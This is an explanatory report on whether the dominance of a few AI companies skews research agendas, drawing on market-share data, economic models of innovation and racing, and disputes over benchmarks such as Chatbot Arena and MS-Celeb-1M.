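# How the dominance of a few AI companies shapes research, privacy and security

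## What is being claimed, and how concentrated is AI research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the design, training and testing of computer systems that do tasks people need intelligence for, such as translating a text or writing software. Until the early 2000s, universities and companies split this work fairly evenly. Companies now do more of it, largely because the leading method, deep learning, improves with more data and processing power, which both cost money. Four firms (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, and Alibaba in China) now build about half of the best-known new systems.

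Critics think this arrangement bends research out of shape. On their account the companies work on whatever will pay. Work that serves the public but earns little goes short, with privacy and security as the usual examples, and countries that rely on these companies end up weaker for it. That is really several claims packed together, and a person could accept one while rejecting the next:

- The mix of problems that AI researchers work on differs from the mix that society needs.
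- Commercial aims cause the difference.
- Having a few firms instead of many makes it worse.

A *research agenda* is the set of problems a field works on and the effort each receives. A hospital where ten doctors study heart disease and one studies rare allergies has a research agenda, even if nobody wrote it down. *Skew* is a lasting gap between the problems a field works on and those whose solution would benefit society most. Drug firms, for example, invest much less in research on the diseases of poor countries than the number of sufferers would justify. A temporary gap doesn't count as skew, because every field takes time to turn to a new problem.

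The *profit effect* is the skew in research that any profit-seeking firm would cause, however many rivals it had. For example, a drug whose patent has expired might work against a second disease. A trial would cost millions, and every competitor could sell the drug afterwards, so no firm would run the trial, whether there were a hundred drug firms or two hundred.

The *concentration effect* is the further change in research, for better or worse, that comes from having few firms instead of many. If two companies make all of a country's door locks, they may leave a known weakness unfixed because their customers have nowhere else to go, but they may also be rich enough to run a testing laboratory that fifty small locksmiths could never have afforded. A claim that concentration makes research worse therefore needs its own evidence.

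That evidence gets harder to find with each claim. Showing skew requires a measure of what society needs, which people dispute. Showing a profit effect requires comparing what companies study with what similar researchers without commercial aims study. Showing a concentration effect would ideally require comparing an AI industry of few firms with one of many, but there is only one AI industry.

People who make the case emphasise different parts of it. In Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson, both then at MIT, focus mostly on the profit effect. They argue that companies want to commercialise science, so they will pass over work on AI's social consequences, or on health care, that a university might take up. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is more concerned about concentration, arguing that the established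 technology firms can use their control of computing, data and distribution to keep new firms and their inventions off the market. A US government commission had similarly warned in 2021 that consolidation threatened American competitiveness. Newspaper articles tend not to separate the two arguments. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, moves straight from the share of leading models that companies make to the case for giving the public a say.

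### Why the inputs favour large firms

Modern AI research runs on processing power, data and skilled people, and large firms have an edge in all of them.

*Compute* is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Training a model is a one-off cost that a large firm can spread over a hundred million customers, while a university department has to bear it alone. These costs outgrew public research budgets some time ago. In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, about what Google's parent company had spent in 2019 on a single laboratory, DeepMind. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. Academics have to queue for compute. Demand for AI chips on Canada's national research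 computing platform has grown 25-fold since 2013, and by the early 2020s the platform could meet only about a fifth of it. Hardware also fails during large training runs, and few university groups employ the specialist engineers needed to repair it.

Companies collect data as a by-product of doing business. WhatsApp's users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and no university has anything comparable. Larger models also need more examples, so extra compute helps a firm more if it also has the data. Text on the open web used to narrow this gap because anyone could copy it, but AI developers increasingly pay for material. Amazon, for instance, licensed the New York Times's content for training in May 2025.

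One result points the other way. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. By cleaning and selecting its training data carefully, the institute matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models), according to Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Careful data preparation can evidently make up for a model's smaller size to some degree, though a few benchmark scores don't establish that the two models are equally useful.

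Much of the know-how for training large models isn't in textbooks but is held by the people who have done it, and firms bid for them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that when Meta decided to catch up with its rivals in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to top researchers along with enormous pay offers. Zuckerberg also promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Researchers who want to work on the largest models have to go where the computing power is, so a firm that has one of these inputs finds it easier to get the others.

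### What companies' lead looked like by 2021

Many of the figures in this debate come from MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, which Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. They used data spanning many years to track who built the ten largest models each year, with the number of parameters as a proxy for compute, and who held the best score on 20 benchmarks, from image recognition to machine translation and robotics. They also counted company co-authors on papers at the leading AI conferences and traced where new AI PhDs from North American universities went to work.

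| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best benchmark results, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |
| Leading conference papers, with at least one company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| New AI PhDs | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |

By 2021, companies had almost entirely taken over the building of large models and the top of the leaderboards. Their share of conference papers was much smaller. A paper counts toward that share if even one co-author works at a company, yet 62% of the papers in 2020 had no company author. Papers are a better guide than very large models to the problems researchers are working on, so industry probably had less influence over the research agenda than the 96% suggests.

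All of these figures also compare companies with everyone else. Industry's share of the largest models would be 96% however many firms had built them. The data support a premise of the profit effect, that profit-seeking organisations do much of the work, but they are not evidence for or against the concentration effect.

Still, company research on this scale matters more in AI than it would in some other fields. Private firms and public or non-profit funders have split pharmaceutical research roughly evenly in recent decades. According to Thompson, in Eastwood's *Study*, this works because universities can look for new drug targets at reasonable cost and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies. Basic and applied research are harder to separate in AI. In 2017, Google researchers devised the transformer, the design ChatGPT is built on. It was basic research, and companies were using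 it in their own models almost at once. Whoever leads in applied work therefore has a strong influence on basic work too. Thompson acknowledges that this has benefits. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software many academics now use to build their models, came out of Meta and Google.

### Who builds the leading models now

The AI Index lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. The United States accounted for 50 and China for 30.

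There is also a count by organisation here, which the *Science* article lacked. OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, so four firms made about half. xAI followed with five. Many other organisations released between one and four each, including Meta, the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance, and LG of South Korea. That is concentrated, but much less so than people assume when they take the 90% figure to describe a few giant companies.

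The research group Epoch AI chooses the models in this count by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation, so the list is not a census of AI research. The first criterion favors developers with the most compute. The list also shows how little developers now disclose to outsiders, since they kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models.

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models that the public can use. One commentator, Pejic (2026), argued within days of Anthropic's stock market flotation that it had left only two firms in contention. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, he describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of new shares at a lower valuation than the last).

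### Where a few firms hold the market, and where they compete

*Market concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of the inputs it depends on. In AI it is highest at the bottom of the supply chain. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes virtually every leading AI chip, and Nvidia-designed chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute. The next layer up is the cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share of 61% was almost the same as a year earlier, although Google had gained three points and Amazon had lost three.

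Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated, and the concentration is increasing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

However, owning chips is different from using them for leading models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to cloud customers and to tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use, often from competitors. Google supplies both, and Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use xAI's machines.

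There is plenty of rivalry among the model makers themselves. The best collection of evidence is a study that CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications firms, commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics. Companies launched more than 90 models in 2025, and the top place on a widely followed coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months. The price of performance at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens (fragments of text, often a word or less) when it was new to roughly $0.40 by the end of 2025. 78% of business customers use models from at least two families.

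CCIA has an interest in the answer, and some of these numbers are weaker evidence of competition than others. Prices for a fixed level of quality would fall somewhat even under a monopoly, because the technology keeps getting cheaper to run. The 13 changes of lead may all have been among the same three or four firms. The finding that 78% of customers keep a second supplier seems to me the most telling, since it bears directly on whether a model maker can neglect its customers without losing them.

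CCIA also reports that on one gateway, a service through which developers reach many models, the three largest American developers' share of use fell from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026. Developers who use a gateway are the most inclined to switch, so the drop was probably smaller elsewhere. Meanwhile, *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. These findings can both be true if newcomers are winning cheap, high-volume work while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the customers who pay most.

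Many of the newcomers are Chinese, and many of their models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run the trained parameters. This limits what any seller can charge for a model of similar quality. Chinese companies also produced a large share of the notable models in 2025, although Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. This is evidence against the view that whoever controls the compute dominates the field.

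A *dominant firm* is one large enough to act without much fear of losing customers to rivals. On this evidence, the description fits TSMC and Nvidia fairly well and the big cloud companies in part. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly, at least for now.

That could change quickly. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year, while the world total, including theirs, triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A crash could also concentrate the market. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms would absorb their failing rivals, as happened with the railroads. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, treats the structure of the market as unsettled and sketches four futures, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how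 much capital it takes to build one. The laboratories collect oligopoly profits in only one of the four, while the suppliers of chips and compute do well in all of them.

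## Why would companies choose the wrong problems, and does dominance make it worse?

Whether a few companies dominate AI matters for research only if firms with few rivals choose different projects from firms with many. Economists have studied that question since the early 1960s, mostly with manufacturers and drug companies in mind. Their models suggest that dominance encourages some kinds of research and discourages others, and that fierce rivalry also causes harm.

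### Benefits that a firm can't collect

A company funds a research project when it expects to earn more than the project costs, without counting the project's effects on anyone else. Suppose a project costs 10, earns the company 8 and saves other firms 40. Society would gain 38, but the company would lose 2, so it won't fund the project. The 40 saved by other firms is a *spillover*, meaning a benefit or harm of a firm's activity that falls on others and does not enter its accounts. Research produces a lot of spillovers.

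Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, traced this to the fact that research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they have no reason to pay. Anyone who does buy it can copy it at almost no cost. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow's example is the discovery that some metal resists high heat. The discoverer might be able to charge manufacturers who use the metal, but could hardly charge another inventor who hears of the result, tests related metals and finds a better one. Similarly, Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

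Basic research suffers most, because its results are useful mainly to other researchers. If a firm keeps those results secret, others have less to build on and research slows down. Arrow concluded that private firms would invest too little in research, especially basic research, so governments or other bodies that don't need a profit would have to pay for much of it. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites a later estimate that fits his general claim about underinvestment. It puts society's return on innovation at twice the innovator's own, though it is not specific to AI.

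AI systems can also harm people who have never been customers of the companies that built them, such as real people shown in AI-generated sexual images without their consent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source.

This kind of neglect is part of the profit effect, but a firm's size can reduce it. A firm with most of the customers gets more of any benefit that goes to customers in general. A large firm can also take more risks. Research often fails, and nobody sells insurance against failure because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. Arrow thought a large corporation could imperfectly insure itself by running many small projects.

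### Why an established firm may not want a better product

Arrow also found a reason for dominant firms to do less research. An established firm gains less than a newcomer from an invention that replaces something it already sells. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

Suppose a unit costs 10 to make, and an invention cuts the cost to 9. If many firms compete, the price is 10 and customers buy 100 units, so the inventor can charge the producers a royalty of 1 per unit and collect 100. Now suppose a single firm, safe from competition, serves the same customers, who buy 10 fewer units for every increase of 1 in the price. This firm does best by charging 15, selling 50 units and making a profit of 250. With the invention, its best price is 14.50, and it sells 55 units for a profit of 302.50. The invention is worth 100 to the outside inventor but only 52.50 to the monopolist, which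 sells fewer units and so saves on fewer. The more an invention cuts costs, the wider this gap becomes, until it equals the monopolist's entire old profit.

Arrow's argument assumes a monopolist that is safe from new entrants, and he counted a firm with only a temporary monopoly as closer to the competitive case. OpenAI and Anthropic are far from being such monopolists, since their customers mostly keep a second supplier. Arrow also set aside the problem of copying. If a monopolist is better able to prevent others from copying its inventions, that counts in monopoly's favour, and he considered it the only argument that does.

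His comparison is about cheaper ways to make an existing product. New products are different because they can sell alongside the old one. In the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist that would own both products can have more reason to innovate than a newcomer that would have to compete with the old product's seller. In one version, this happens if and only if the new product is better than the old one.

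### Both effects in one example

Suppose every project costs 10. One project fixes a security flaw in software that all AI companies rely on. The fix is worth 60 to users in total, and each company can earn back its own users' share of that value through prices or loyalty. The other project is a new product that would earn 50 for whichever company launches it, but would reduce the profit from the established firm's current product by 45.

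| Project | Firm considering it | Gain to that firm | Cost | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix | Serves 60% of users | 36 | 10 | Yes |
| Security fix | Serves 10% of users | 6 | 10 | No |
| New product | Established firm | 50 − 45 = 5 | 10 | No |
| New product | Newcomer | 50 | 10 | Yes |

The dominant firm fixes the security flaw but doesn't launch the new product, while in a market of small firms someone launches the product and nobody fixes the flaw. Dominance would therefore look good for research to someone who studied only security, and bad to someone who studied only new products.

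Any firm with more than a sixth of users would come out ahead by paying for the fix, so it doesn't take a firm with 60%. If there were five equal firms, each would gain 12 by spending 10, but each would rather gain 12 from another firm's spending, so all five may wait. A firm with 60% of users and only tiny rivals knows that nobody else will pay.

Society may also be better off without the new product. The newcomer earns 50, but 45 of that used to go to the established firm, so companies as a group spend 10 to gain 5. The product is worth having only if users gain more than 5 from it. Rivalry can produce too much of this kind of research as well as too little.

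The established firm's decision changes if it expects a newcomer to launch the product anyway. It will then lose the 45 whatever it does, so spending 10 to earn 50 is a good deal. The decision therefore depends on the threat of entry, which can be real even when one firm has most of the customers. Corrigan's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (CSET, 2025) draws this lesson for AI from AT&T, which kept its answering machine off the market when no rival could threaten its telephone business.

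### How much competition produces the most innovation?

If competition both helps and hurts research, a middle level of competition may yield the most. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found an *inverted U*, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls.

Their explanation depends on how close firms are to each other in technology. Two firms with equally good technology undercut each other until neither earns much, so either would gain a lot by pulling ahead, and tougher competition increases that gain. A firm that is far behind also earns little now, but catching up would only bring it into the same price war, so tougher competition discourages it from trying. Where competition is weak, firms that are level have little reason to break away and tend to stay level, so a bit more competition spurs them on. Where competition is strong, many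 industries have already separated into leaders and stragglers, and more competition mostly discourages the stragglers.

Aghion and colleagues studied 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and took thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition. A successful inventor can drive out its rivals, which would make innovation look like a product of weak competition. To guard against this, they used changes in competition caused by government decisions, such as the Thatcher privatisations and the European single market. They still found an inverted U, with innovation peaking close to the typical industry's level of competition.

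Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, analysed the same data with different statistical methods and also found an inverted U, with a probability above 99% that the slope goes from positive to negative. But his analysis, like the original, assumed that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and the result depends on that assumption. He also doubted how well patents measure innovation and how well same-year profit margins measure competition.

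The doubt about a common curve is serious for AI, because a curve fitted to brewing, steel and textiles may not suit an industry that rebuilds its main product several times a year. Even if it did, nobody could tell from it which side of the peak AI is on. Corrigan wants policymakers to take the curve into account, but worries mainly about AI having too little competition.

A firm can be very large and still have strong rivals, as Google does in AI, so evidence about firm size doesn't settle arguments about dominance. *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, cites a review of 95 studies which found that larger firms innovate more on average, but this doesn't show that protection from competition helps innovation. Corrigan, summarising other research, writes that large firms spend more on research but get less from it, and tend to improve existing products instead of introducing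 new kinds.

### Too many people on the same problem

The inverted U is about how much firms innovate, but the complaint about AI is largely about which problems they choose. A field could produce plenty of patents while working on the wrong problems.

Hopenhayn and Squintani show that this can happen even if inventors collect the full value of what they invent, so that there are no spillovers in Arrow's sense. In their simplest case, with numbers added, two researchers can each work on problem A, worth 60, or problem B, worth 40. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 50% chance of solving it. If both work on the same problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 75%, because sometimes both succeed and one success is wasted.

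If the two researchers take one problem each, the expected value is 30 from A plus 20 from B, or 50. If both work on A, the expected value is 75% of 60, or 45, so splitting up is better for society. But a researcher who joins the other on A can expect half of the 45, or 22.50, compared with only 20 from B, so both work on A. Part of the second researcher's expected reward comes from reducing the first one's chance of winning, which benefits no one else.

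Patents don't fix this, since they reward people for solving a problem and nobody owns a problem that is still open. A single firm that employed both researchers would fix it, at least in this small case, because it would earn 50 by assigning them to different problems and only 45 by assigning them to the same one. Here concentration improves the choice of problems, but the model leaves out the dangers of a single employer, such as its incentive to protect an existing product.

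Hopenhayn and Squintani observe that academic researchers also crowd into fashionable areas. So a rush toward large language models would not prove that commercial motives caused it.

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) considers cases where the private and social value of innovation differ. Research will favour harmful technologies such as fossil fuels as long as nobody charges for the harm to outsiders. It also favours products with high profit margins. Acemoglu's example is a melanoma drug that sold for $120,000 per treatment and extended life by about four months, while preventive medicine tends to earn less. Other distortions arise when firms fail to coordinate on a better approach and when markets take no account of inequality.

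Researchers' tastes can also distort which problems get chosen. Acemoglu's example is AI, where many researchers most admire systems that match humans at a task. This draws effort toward replacing workers and away from tools that would help them. Because this distortion doesn't depend on profit or concentration, it would occur in universities as well as companies. Acemoglu estimated only the effects of outside harms and profit margins, because the other causes are hard to measure. He found sizeable losses in automation, health care and energy, but his estimates are rough and do not cover AI research.

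*Mergers and innovation portfolios* (Moraga‐González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2022) shows that a merger can help or hurt consumers by changing the mix of projects firms pursue. Rival firms put too much into the most profitable project, partly to take sales from each other. After a merger they have less reason to do so and move some effort to the alternative. Consumers gain if firms kept an especially large part of the profitable project's value for themselves, but lose if that project gave consumers more than the alternative. Whether concentration makes AI research worse therefore depends on which neglected projects a larger firm would turn to.

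### How rivalry can cause neglect

A firm with many rivals may avoid useful work that is slow. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) illustrates this with a pandemic. The first invention is worth 10 if it is a vaccine and 6 if it is a drug. Whichever comes second is worth half what it would have been worth first, because people need it less. Society gets 10 + 3 = 13 if the vaccine comes first and 6 + 5 = 11 if the drug does. The vaccine should come first, but it is harder to develop, so a firm with many rivals may work on the drug instead.

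A lone firm will eventually collect the reward for both, so it can start with the vaccine. With ten firms, each has only a one-in-ten chance at the second discovery once someone makes the first. Its expected reward therefore depends mostly on being first, and the drug is the quicker way to be first. In the model, this incentive to choose the drug is proportional to the number of rivals, so a lone firm doesn't have it. Larger rewards can make the problem worse because they attract more firms.

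Bryan and colleagues then estimated the size of the problem from what companies did in the first six months of Covid-19, before governments began to subsidise vaccines heavily. They estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under the best plan for society. Racing accounted for 10.2% of that gap, the share that remained when they assumed companies collected the full social value of their inventions. In this case, most of the gap came from the older problem that firms can't collect all the benefits.

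*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows that firms also sometimes choose needlessly difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value from them. But most discussion of AI concerns haste. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* suggests that races to publish, sell and win national prestige encourage short-term work on the dominant method.

For the leading AI companies, the slow work includes safety testing. A company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this as a race between three laboratories through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in every field. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market but also makes a catastrophe more likely. The catastrophe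 would ruin all three laboratories, but each counts only its own losses. In the model, they finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months if a common rule set how much compute each could use to make its models more capable.

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from a published scenario, and he adjusted the strength of competition until the model reproduced it. So the result shows how much competition might matter if the scenario is right, and is not a forecast. Gan also holds safety spending fixed, so the laboratories in his model can speed up but can't divert money from safety to do it. His result on concentration is clearer. Adding laboratories gives each one more reason to race, as long as the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many there are. He cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms moves resources toward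 speed.

Gan's model implies that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that suits them all. The leak of knowledge that discourages research in Arrow's model would therefore also remove the reason to race. Companies publish late and selectively, so the effect would be weaker in practice.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that may race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. The firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide how capable their systems are.

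There is some evidence from an experiment with people as well as from mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants play a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's previous move. A game can't reproduce the lawsuits or objections from engineers that a real company might face. But the leader in AI changes often, so most laboratories are behind a competitor most of the time.

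Companies know about the problem. OpenAI's charter warns of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this passage and suggests that laboratories cooperate on safety research. In the earlier example, this would let the five equal firms share the cost of the security fix instead of waiting for each other.

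### When rivalry makes firms more careful

Whether competition leads companies to neglect safety depends on who pays for mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which competing businesses build another company's language model into their services, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their combined profit. The company that supplies the language model may spend too little on safety, because its fees recover only part of the benefit.

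Tsoy's result differs from Gan's because he deliberately leaves out catastrophes and deals with everyday errors. A travel agency bears the damage from its own chatbot's mistakes, whereas Gan's laboratories share the damage with everyone. The two models are compatible. Competition should make firms more careful about faults that customers notice and blame on them, and less careful about harms that fall on others.

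How a company earns money also affects how much it spends on security. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2026) starts from the fact that hackers prefer to attack large firms, which gives customers a reason to choose small ones. Better security makes size less of a drawback, so firms compete harder for each customer and prices fall. Firms that compete on price therefore always spend too little on security, though a monopolist may not. Services funded by advertising use security to attract users from rivals, and may even spend too much on it. By this account, an AI company that sells subscriptions could treat a security flaw differently from one that sells advertisements.

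### What the evidence should look like

These theories lead to different expectations about privacy, security and basic research.

| If this is the main cause | Basic research | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillovers | Companies do little work that rivals could use. The largest firms do the most. | Companies protect their own products and neglect shared tools. Firms with more users do more. | Companies neglect people who aren't customers, including people whom other users' data exposes. |
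| Replacement effect | Established firms avoid methods that would make their current models obsolete. | Little effect, since a fix rarely replaces a product. | Firms that earn money from personal data avoid products that work without it. Newcomers build them. |
| Crowding into popular topics | Too many researchers pursue the same few questions, in universities as well as companies. | Too few researchers, if other topics bring more money or prestige. | Too few researchers, for the same reason. |
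| Racing | Companies drop long projects when rivals are close. | Companies shorten tests before a rival's release. | Companies leave out protections that would delay a release. |

Spillovers and racing can predict opposite effects of concentration. If spillovers explain the neglect of shared security work, we would expect a company to do more of it as its share of users grows. If racing explains it, we would expect a company to do more when it is well ahead of its nearest rival. A market with few firms could therefore have good or bad security, depending on whether one firm is well ahead or all of them are close together.

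If companies that don't earn money from personal data do as little privacy work as those that do, the replacement effect is probably not the reason. Spillovers or racing would be more likely.

To test whether profit affects which problems companies choose, we can compare them with university researchers, who compete for prestige and jobs but have no product to protect or release. If university researchers neglect the same topics, fashion may be the cause and profit may have little to do with it. But the comparison is not clean, because many university researchers use the companies' models and software, take their money or hope to work for them.

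## How do companies' priorities reach researchers outside them?

A computer science professor may train her model on photographs that Microsoft collected, using software that Google gave away and chips that Nvidia designed for far larger customers. One of those customers may then hire her best doctoral student. These companies don't tell her what to study, but their data, software and chips make some problems much easier for her to work on than others.

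Companies influence university researchers, which is one reason that comparing companies with universities can't cleanly isolate the effect of profit. The evidence is strongest for influence through hiring. Research grants are the most direct way to buy influence, but they support only about a tenth of papers at leading conferences.

### From a Microsoft dataset to university papers

Machine learning depends on *datasets*, large collections of examples that researchers use to train and test models. A dataset that a field agrees to use as its test becomes a benchmark, and researchers often need a good score on it to get published. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to government funders, who introduced it after a slump in the 1980s to find out what their grants were achieving. Benchmarks have therefore always given the people who set them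 some power over other people's work.

In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million photographs of 100,000 well-known people that its researchers had gathered from the web. The researchers also set the task of recognising a face and linking it to the right entry in a database. They had in mind uses such as captioning pictures and analysing news footage, which would be valuable to a company that runs a search engine.

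University groups adopted MS-Celeb-1M because it saved them work they could never have paid for. A doctoral student could download the photographs, train a new method and report an accuracy that any reviewer could compare with the previous year's best. Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that it was one of the eight datasets face recognition papers used most. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government had fully funded four of the eight, and those four accounted for about a third of all uses.

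The benchmark measured how often a method identified the person correctly. It didn't measure whether a method worked equally well on dark and light skin or needed fewer people's photographs, so a student who worked on either had no score to report. Microsoft hadn't asked the people in the photographs for permission, and it withdrew the dataset in 2019 after critics objected. By then other groups had copies and had spent three years tuning methods to it. Privacy could have been part of the research problem, but it came up as a reason to withdraw the data.

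Microsoft didn't have to tell universities to work on face recognition. Two governments were also paying for similar data, so Microsoft wasn't alone in its interest. A market of many smaller firms would probably have wanted the same technology, but few of them could have afforded to collect ten million photographs and give them away.

Koch and colleagues found a similar pattern across machine learning. More than half of the 43,140 dataset uses they studied involved datasets from just twelve institutions. They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly researchers on the same task used the available datasets, where 0 means every dataset gets equal use and 1 means one dataset gets all of it. The typical task scored 0.60 in 2020, close to the 0.63 for incomes in South Africa. The score had been rising since 2015, though the rise was weaker in research on language. Researchers also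 borrowed datasets from other tasks, and only about 7% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose.

Universities are among the institutions that created the popular datasets, so these figures don't measure company control. Sharing a dataset also saves money, because a rich institution pays to build it once and everyone else can use it for free. It also helps the field quickly agree on whether a new method is better. Koch and colleagues suspect that benchmarks let a few institutions set the agenda for everyone, but they did not test this.

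### Practising for the test

Chatbots are hard to grade against a list of correct answers, so researchers turned to votes. Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their own question and asks which is better. Companies, journalists and academics quote the resulting ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a handful of companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and luck in the voting typically moved each score up or down by about 10 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 20 points better than it was.

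LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy LMArena published in March 2024. It puts the gain from testing many versions at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. That is right for a model that stays on the site for months, but the first ranking after a launch, when the press is paying attention, is the most open to luck.

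The data from the Arena's votes may matter more, because a company that sees more of the questions can train its models on what visitors like to ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test has 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show what would happen in the Arena. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer them.

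Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes with OpenAI and Google, and they began investigating after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than expected. But the two sides nearly agree about who gets the data. The critics calculate that open-weight and fully open models together received 38.6% of it, and LMArena puts open models' share at 40.9%.

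The Arena provides university groups with human judgements that would be expensive to buy. But a visitor comparing two answers can't tell whether either model would repeat a stranger's phone number or write code with a security hole, so researchers who fix these problems don't improve their model's ranking.

Companies also revise the benchmarks that academics create. University researchers created SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and OpenAI produced a cleaned-up version. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter accepts on his blog (2025) that the changes addressed real faults, but suspects that OpenAI chose the remedy that best suited its own models. He also cites the researcher Alejandro Cuadron, who ran the revised test on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than the company had reported.

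### What outsiders can do with a company's model

A researcher who wants to study an AI model depends on how its maker released it.

| Release | What an outside researcher can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Send questions and study the answers | The model's inner workings, and an exact repeat once the company changes or retires it |
| Open weights | Look inside the model, retrain it and repeat old experiments | Usually the training data, and so the origin of much of its behaviour |
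| Weights, code and data all public | Train it again with one thing changed | Behaviour that appears only in larger models |
| Internal use only | Read what the company publishes | Everything else |

Researchers can use a paid interface to measure how often a model gives bad medical advice. To find out why it does, or whether it memorised a patient's records in training, they need the training data, so they will probably study a smaller model whose makers have published theirs. The findings may not hold for the models that most people use.

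Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce the proprietary systems on which their own research depends. They add that free or cheap AI tools help with programming and statistics, giving poorly funded departments abilities that only elite laboratories used to have. These tools help less where the internet is unreliable or researchers work in a language other than English.

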